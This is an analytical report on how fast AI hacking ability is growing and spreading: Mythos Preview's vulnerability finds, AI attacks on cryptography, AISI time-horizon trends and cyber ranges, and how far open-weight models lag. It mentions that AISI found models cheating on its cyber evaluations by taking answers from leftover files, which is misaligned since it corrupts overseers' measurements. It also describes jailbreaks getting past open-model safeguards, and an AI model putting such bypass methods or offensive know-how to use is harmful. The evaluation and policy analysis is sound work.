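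Mythos Preview also failed at some important tasks. It found a number of Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but could not exploit any of them despite several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of protection. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues suspect that protections that only make an attacker's work tedious will become less effective, since a model can complete tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to remain important.

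### How much have others confirmed?

Anthropic's researchers wrote in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By then, professional security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic hired the contractors, and the total assumes that the unchecked reports are about as good as those 198.

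Outsiders could check very little at first, because the software's makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a report, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can use the fingerprint to verify that it is the one the company had in April. The thousands of finds without fingerprints can't be checked this way.

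The searches were cheap. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, or under $500 each if there were about 40. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

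The $500 is not directly comparable with the hundreds of thousands of pounds that the NCSC once gave as the price of a zero-day. Those zero-days came with working exploits, whereas the worst of the OpenBSD finds could only crash a machine, and the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit at all. The $500 presumably also excludes the wages of the people who check the reports. These can easily become the larger cost, particularly for logic bugs, which do not cause a crash that would confirm a report.

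### Was Mythos a leap?

The most careful outside assessment is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a rival from about the same time, was two or three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, so the review is evidence of a real jump in that skill. Government tests, such as the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also support this conclusion.

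Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, partly because no benchmark for it was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The new model may not explain all of that rise, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching.

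There is some evidence that other AI tools could have found the flaws that Anthropic publicised. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models recognise several of them, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large project. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that were not real, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in existence, so it may have had few flaws left to find.

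Companies with access to Mythos were more impressed. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, thought that frontier models had done a year's worth of its usual attack testing in under three weeks. Neither statement shows the effect of Mythos alone, and the second also covers OpenAI's models.

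The crash counts in the table are a fairer comparison, because each model got one run from each starting point. They suggest that the newer model is modestly better at finding flaws. However, this is Anthropic's own test, it only covers flaws that cause crashes, and a run of the newer model may well have cost more.

False reports probably explain part of the practical difference. The curl maintainers and Cloudflare, an internet services company, both thought Mythos Preview produced few of them, even though curl received four false reports and only one true report. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves the flaw is real. Better exploitation therefore makes discovery more useful even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June, and Epoch AI expected the same conclusions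 to hold for it.

### Weaknesses in encryption itself

Some flaws in encryption are ordinary programming mistakes, which a patch can fix. Mythos Preview found several in widely used cryptography libraries, including one that let an attacker bypass the certificate check, which is how a browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real website. But if the mathematical method itself turns out to be weaker than experts believed, every correct implementation of it is weak too, and everyone has to move to another method, which can take years.

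The security of RSA, one of the oldest public-key encryption methods still in use, depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors, as *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains. The owner of a key multiplies two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product *N* together with a number *e*. The owner also keeps a secret number *d*, chosen so that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With primes of 3 and 11, *N* is 33 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 20. If *e* is 3, then *d* is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Anyone can factor 33 and find *d*, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Someone who could factor those could read messages meant for the owner and forge the owner's digital signature.

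Code-breaking suits AI agents for the same reason that looking for crashes does. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that it has exact goals and instant feedback. For example, an agent that proposes two factors of a number can multiply them to check its answer immediately. The paper also reports that language models get stuck on difficult problems unless researchers connect them to solvers, other specialised software and computing clusters.

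In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, a challenge number 896 bits long. It was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). No one could yet break 2,048-bit keys without a quantum computer.

In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves, according to Kovacs (2026), *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. A Russian account, Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the saving in computing cost at 3.5-fold, and its headline mentions four billion queries for a single forgery. A saving of that size matters only when an attack is already close to affordable.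 Security standards had already deprecated keys this short, and other researchers had shown a practical forgery against them in September, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). The danger is mostly to old equipment that still uses these keys, since keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

AI has also weakened newer methods. In July Anthropic described an attack, developed by a researcher with Mythos Preview, on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack halves the effective size of the key. If breaking a scheme took 2¹²⁸ steps, such an attack would cut this to 2⁶⁴, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. But HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST competition, and such competitions exist partly to expose weak schemes before people depend on them. A second attack applied only to a simplified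 version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, describes the two results as very different in quality.

The discoveries behind the American announcement of 2 December may be more serious. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, not in anyone's code. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer methods that NIST has approved to resist quantum computers. The companies didn't name the affected methods, so there is no basis for linking these discoveries to Google DeepMind's work on RSA.

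Like the US agencies, the companies see no immediate threat, but they have sped up the move of their own systems to post-quantum methods. They had planned it for several years from now and now aim for the first half of 2027. Waiting is risky even if nobody can use the weaknesses yet. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, US adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The US and British governments aim to complete the change by the start of 2031.

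## How fast is AI's hacking ability growing?

The Five Eyes agencies told company leaders in June 2026 that the timeline was months, not years, but gave no figures. The best public figures come from AISI, which has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. It uses short tasks that each test a particular skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack over many steps. AISI has to keep building harder tests because new models solve nearly everything in the old ones.

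### Four levels of skill

AISI's narrow suite is a set of 96 short tasks covering cryptography, attacking websites, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code). Each task is self-contained, so the model doesn't have to find its way around a network.

AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for the 70 tasks it uses to compare new models with old ones:

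| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the leading models solved just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

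These percentages show that models have improved, but they are a poor measure of how fast. It isn't clear whether going from 10% to 50% is a bigger step than from 50% to 90%, and no score can go above 100%. AISI therefore also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### Calculating a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI borrowed the method from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and describes its own version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

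To determine how long each task takes a person, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how much it can think and act. AISI uses each model's success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

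Suppose a model solves 95% of the tasks that take an expert five minutes, 80% of those that take 16 minutes and 40% of those that take an hour. Its 80% time horizon is 16 minutes, and its 50% horizon is between 16 minutes and an hour.

AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, is 16 minutes. This is how long an expert would need, and the model may be much faster or slower. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the narrow suite.

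To measure the speed of progress, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated that d was 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Starting from 16 minutes, the two estimates give very different results:

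| Time since the start | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 1 year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 2 years | 2 hours 8 minutes | about 9 hours |

For example, a doubling time of 8 months gives a one-year figure of 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45, while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94. The faster trend is about twice as high after one year and more than four times as high after two, so an error in the doubling time distorts a long forecast much more than a short one.

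AISI describes the drop in its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration, but that doesn't mean progress suddenly sped up between November and February. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* had called 8 months an upper bound, so AISI already thought the true doubling time might be shorter. That report's data also went back to early 2023, when models could complete only tasks shorter than ten minutes at a 50% success rate. The February estimate left out those early years, when progress was slower.

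### Models that went off the scale

Two models tested in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than expected from either trend. The narrow suite has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

At the faster trend, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to only 39 by the time Mythos Preview appeared about six months later. This comparison exaggerates the jump, because AISI considers Sonnet 4.5 to have been weaker at hacking than the best models of its time. But that probably explains only a small part of the difference between 39 minutes and more than eight hours.

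AISI can't tell how long the new models' horizons are, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. A model that solves everything up to that length might fail at 15 hours or at 50. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon at all. METR (2026) notes that many benchmarks comparing models to people stop being useful once models get very good.

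AISI has the least data on the longest tasks, with only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them. Its estimates are too high if those six suit AI unusually well, or too low if they suit it badly. The trend is based on a small number of models but doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. With any single model left out, the February estimate is still between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

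The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. AISI reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so at the same rate the limit of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2. A serious attacker targeting a company would presumably spend more. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models. The Decoder reports that larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25% in AISI's tests and that newer models gained the most, so the doubling time might have been shorter than 4.7 months with a higher limit.

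Cheating could have the opposite effect, making the time horizon too long if the testers don't notice it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for example, find the answer in a file that the testers left behind by mistake and get credit for a task it never solved. Exploiting other people's mistakes is much of what hackers do, but a score earned this way still doesn't measure the intended skill.

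METR's results for ordinary software tasks are a useful check because METR uses different tasks and a different selection of models. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking. This suggests that hacking skill has been growing at about the same rate as programming skill in general. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, but this does not rule out a jump in ability, because one new model can't move a long trend very far.

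### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A model that can solve short tasks may still be unable to carry out an attack, which requires planning, remembering what it has found and recovering from mistakes. AISI adapted its early tests from capture-the-flag competitions, which involve solving security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own cyber ranges instead because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and largely ignored the monitoring that defenders do.

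The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI's designers laid out a 32-step route that includes exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and analysing unfamiliar programs. They estimate a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that models are scored on nine milestones along the route, so a model that gets halfway receives some credit.

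Before Mythos Preview, no model had averaged more than 16 of the 32 steps, according to CyberScoop. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first to complete all 32. AISI then received a later saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two could easily be luck, but both were clearly better than earlier models.

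Cooling Tower is a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office computer network, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. A few weeks later, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between.

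AI models also hack better when given more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial one. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget produced roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker can therefore buy some extra ability without waiting for a better model, though at a steeply rising price.

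These two ranges are much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI deliberately put vulnerabilities in them, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to get. Nobody is watching the network, and the model loses no points for setting off alerts. In keeping with these limits, AISI concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

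### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that was supposed to last. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The network has separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on its computers. Unlike The Last Ones, which is certain to have a solution, Zero Energy has no planted route through it, and its builders tried not to leave one.

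The models' goal was to gain administrator control over the Windows systems in the research area. AISI gave them that goal and nothing else to go on. The results, published on 1 December 2026, are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with further details from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026):

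| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault interrupted a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, so the news reports that compared those months with the model's five hours were comparing two different tasks. No human team has a published time for Zero Energy.

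GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate is probably above 78%, at least on this network, though not necessarily 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

A more serious problem is that AISI misconfigured the range's network, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The models still had no passwords, but AISI considers their starting position equivalent to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether they could have broken in from the internet. Attackers do exploit configuration mistakes at real companies, but we can't assume that every company has made this one.

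If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the mistake doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the difference in ability may be smaller than the difference in results, which was none versus all.

Zorz lists several other ways the range was easier to attack than a real target. It had no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent patches. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which is unusual today. This could make an attack easier or harder, because a small network gives the attacker less to search but also fewer ways in.

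AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measures what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without them. Someone who asked the public version to do the same would run into refusals and monitoring. According to Thesis9, OpenAI tightened its safeguards for the public release and reserves a more permissive version for vetted security users.

The models probably also did worse because they had no internet access and no human expert to help when they got stuck. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that bigger budgets or better supporting software could have improved them.

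Zero Energy's level of protection is also debatable. AISI describes it as hardened and says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. Under the definition OpenAI published in August, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. But the security company Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The findings are compatible if Zero Energy, which lacked some protections and had an accidental opening, was harder to attack than earlier ranges but not what Irregular would call fully hardened.

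### Did 2026 break the trend?

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in testimony to Congress in June 2026 that recent progress continues the earlier trend. His main evidence, in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole 2026), is a forecast about SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models solve real programming problems. In early 2025, a team of AI security researchers predicted that the best score would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%, which Meserole considers only slightly above the forecast.

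His other evidence is a series of real discoveries. In summer 2024, an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in the SQLite database program during a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley used then-current models to find 15 zero-days, and that summer Google's Big Sleep found about 20. On this view, the large number of flaws that AI found in 2026 continued an increase that had been under way for almost two years.

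Meserole is right that nobody should have been surprised that models could find serious flaws in 2026. The SWE-bench comparison is weaker evidence about the size of the latest step. Scores can't exceed 100%, so near the top, failure rates show improvement more clearly. The forecast implied a 13% failure rate for the best model, while Mythos Preview failed 7% of the problems, about half as many. The leading models a few months earlier had failed around 20%. Meserole himself told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were nearly saturated, which means scores are too high to reveal further improvement.

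The number of flaws discovered is also hard to use as a trend, because it depends on how much searching people pay for as well as on AI's ability. The increase from about 20 flaws in August 2025 to the thousands that Anthropic reported in April 2026 looks like a huge acceleration rather than steady growth, but it may partly reflect more searching.

The new models clearly beat the trend in AISI's time horizons, which measure hacking more directly. In May, AISI thought it was too early to tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It later counted them among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. Epoch AI's review also suggests a jump, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

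A smooth improvement in a model's basic skills can look like a sudden jump when the test is a long attack. In a 32-step attack where every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes only 3% of its attacks (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the numbers would be different, but small gains in reliability would still add up over a long attack.

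Irregular's results fit this explanation. On separate network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 85% and 100%. These gains are useful but far smaller than the difference on Zero Energy, where one model always failed and the other always succeeded.

So Meserole and AISI could both be partly right, because steady progress in the underlying skills may produce sudden changes in what models can do with them. But this doesn't fully explain the spring results, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the trend on the narrow suite, whose tasks are much shorter than a complete attack.

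The Zero Energy results make it less likely that the spring models were an isolated spike, but they can't show how fast progress has been since. AISI says it can't quantify how much harder the new range is than The Last Ones, and it hasn't published results for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy. If that model could already have solved the range in April, later models may have improved less than the headlines suggest.

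The dispute also matters less for network defenders than it may seem, because even on AISI's trend from before the jump, time horizons would double every 4.7 months, or grow almost sixfold in a year. Meserole himself expected the trends to continue.

### What a trend line can forecast

AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. A trend line can still be useful for planning over the next few months, because the rate has less time to change and an error in the doubling time has little effect. A company setting next year's security budget would be unwise to assume that attackers' models will not improve.

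Longer forecasts rely much more on the assumption that the pace of progress won't change. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) suggests that AI could automate hacking campaigns lasting months within "a matter of years", if past progress continues. If leading models could reliably complete 12-hour tasks in April 2026, and a three-month campaign takes one expert about 500 working hours, the length of task that AI can complete would need to double about 5.4 times. That would take a little over two years if each doubling takes 4.7 months, and about three and a half years if each takes 8 months.

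However, a months-long campaign differs from a puzzle in more than length, because the attacker has to wait for opportunities, adapt when the target changes its systems and avoid discovery the whole time. AISI has no tasks that long, so the calculation extends the curve to a kind of work that nobody has tested.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that average performance rises fairly smoothly with more computing power, but that it is hard to predict from older models' results which new tasks a new model will solve. A forecaster might correctly predict the average length of task a new model can complete and still be surprised when it can break into a certain kind of system.

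AISI's forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low so far. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer". Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. This record is a good reason to take fast progress seriously, though it does not guarantee that the next forecast will also be too low.

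The 80% success rate also doesn't reflect what attackers need, which depends on their goals. A criminal who tries to break into a thousand companies may be satisfied with ten successes, while a spy who wants to remain inside a single ministry for a year can't risk a single failure that gets noticed. Models could therefore be useful to the criminal long before they are reliable enough for the spy.

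Less is known about how well models avoid detection than about their other hacking skills, but the limited evidence suggests slower progress. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, even though the newer model was better at attacking networks and exploiting flaws. This difference would not show up in a trend based on undefended ranges. AISI is working on ranges with active defences and plans to test the next version of Zero Energy both from outside the network and from an existing foothold.

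## How soon can hostile groups get the same ability?

The agencies' second premise is that AI's hacking ability will spread to hostile states, criminals and others who don't have it yet. The strongest models belong to a few American companies that control who can use them. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match them at hacking, so a group with no special access has to wait about that long, though some groups may get the ability sooner.

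### Ways to get a capable model

The quickest way for a hostile group to get this ability is to open an account with an AI company and misuse its service. Attackers may hide what they are doing, or find a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. CyberScoop notes that attackers can turn to older commercial models, or to foreign and black-market sources, if the newest models are too well guarded. Older models can still do a lot with good supporting software, known as a harness. According to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, the researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings made with Mythos by running Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a harness.

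A rival developer can copy part of a model's ability by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. Washington and Chinese AI companies are in a dispute over this method, called distillation. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House argued that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skill of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

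In July the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced attacks, so a copied data set would contain few of them. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out, which left little time to copy it.

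Developers can also train models directly on hacking, which better protection against distillation would not prevent. Z.ai, another Chinese company, had its GLM-5.3 model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Theft could eliminate the delay. Someone who stole the file containing a frontier model's parameters could run the model without the developer's monitoring, perhaps before its release. Major state intelligence services seem most likely to succeed, since they already specialise in long, covert intrusions. But they would have little reason to share what they stole, so a theft might greatly help one hostile state without helping criminals or terrorists.

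Open-weight release has the widest reach, because anyone can download the model and no one has to deceive or rob a company first.

### Why safeguards do not come with the download

A company can monitor and ban users only while their requests pass through its own computers. Once someone downloads the model, the only safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI notes is often easy to reverse.

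Testers have found few refusals to overcome. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after testers asked again a few times. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Z.ai did more to prevent misuse of GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards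 on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skill itself in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts and 33.3% for K3. The cuts roughly doubled the failure rate, but the released model was still far better than K3. If hacking skill comes largely from general skill at coding, as Anthropic's account of Mythos suggests, a developer can't filter out much of it without making the model worse at programming.

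### How long is the lag?

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. On AISI's short hacking tasks, for example, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind.

Other researchers have made similar estimates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks. A study summarised by 4o4-ai compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete.

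| Source | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| 4o4-ai, 2026 | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

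AISI's figures suggest that open models' lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October estimate is longer, but it used different tests and a different model, so it doesn't show that the lag grew again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' average lag in general ability at four months since January 2026, and they may be further behind on hacking.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight contender. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the American models averaged 76%. K3 produced no exploits that gave full control, while the American models averaged 20. On The Last Ones,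 the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview, so a lag of four to seven months would imply a large difference between them. The institutes called their assessment preliminary, partly because K3's hosting limited which tests they could run.

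### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a check on the estimate

In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro provided a test of that question three months later.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges. The lag was about four and a half months to K3.1 Pro's release and just under five to the promised date for its weights, towards the short end of AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind.

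The estimated lag depends on which model's release starts the count. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as only modestly better on cyber benchmarks than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI has not reported how Mythos Preview performs on the new ranges. If it would have done about as well as Mythos 5, the lag counted from that date was six and a half to seven months, which would agree with Epoch AI's October figure.

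The detailed results come from Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, and Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

| Range | Starting position | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with basic protections | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
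| Zero Energy | Inside a hardened network with no planted route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to reveal small differences. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19, which is better evidence of a match. The tie on Zero Energy is much weaker evidence, because two models can both fail a test that is too hard even if one is considerably stronger.

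OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solved Zero Energy every time. Adding four to seven months to that date suggests that an open-weight model could do the same between March and June 2027, which fits the NCSC's expectation for 2027. Since the slightly older GPT-6 Astra also solved it, an open-weight model might do so somewhat sooner. But this projection rests on a few comparisons, and the next open-weight developer could be slower or choose not to publish.

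### What an attack costs

Open models are often much cheaper as well. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One such run against each of a thousand companies would cost about $85,000 with Opus or $1,190 with V4-Pro.

However, the cheapest run, by V4-Pro, got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself weaker than the best models of its time. AISI therefore also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. These cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. Opus 4.6 cost only about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2, at $15.17 against $6.12.

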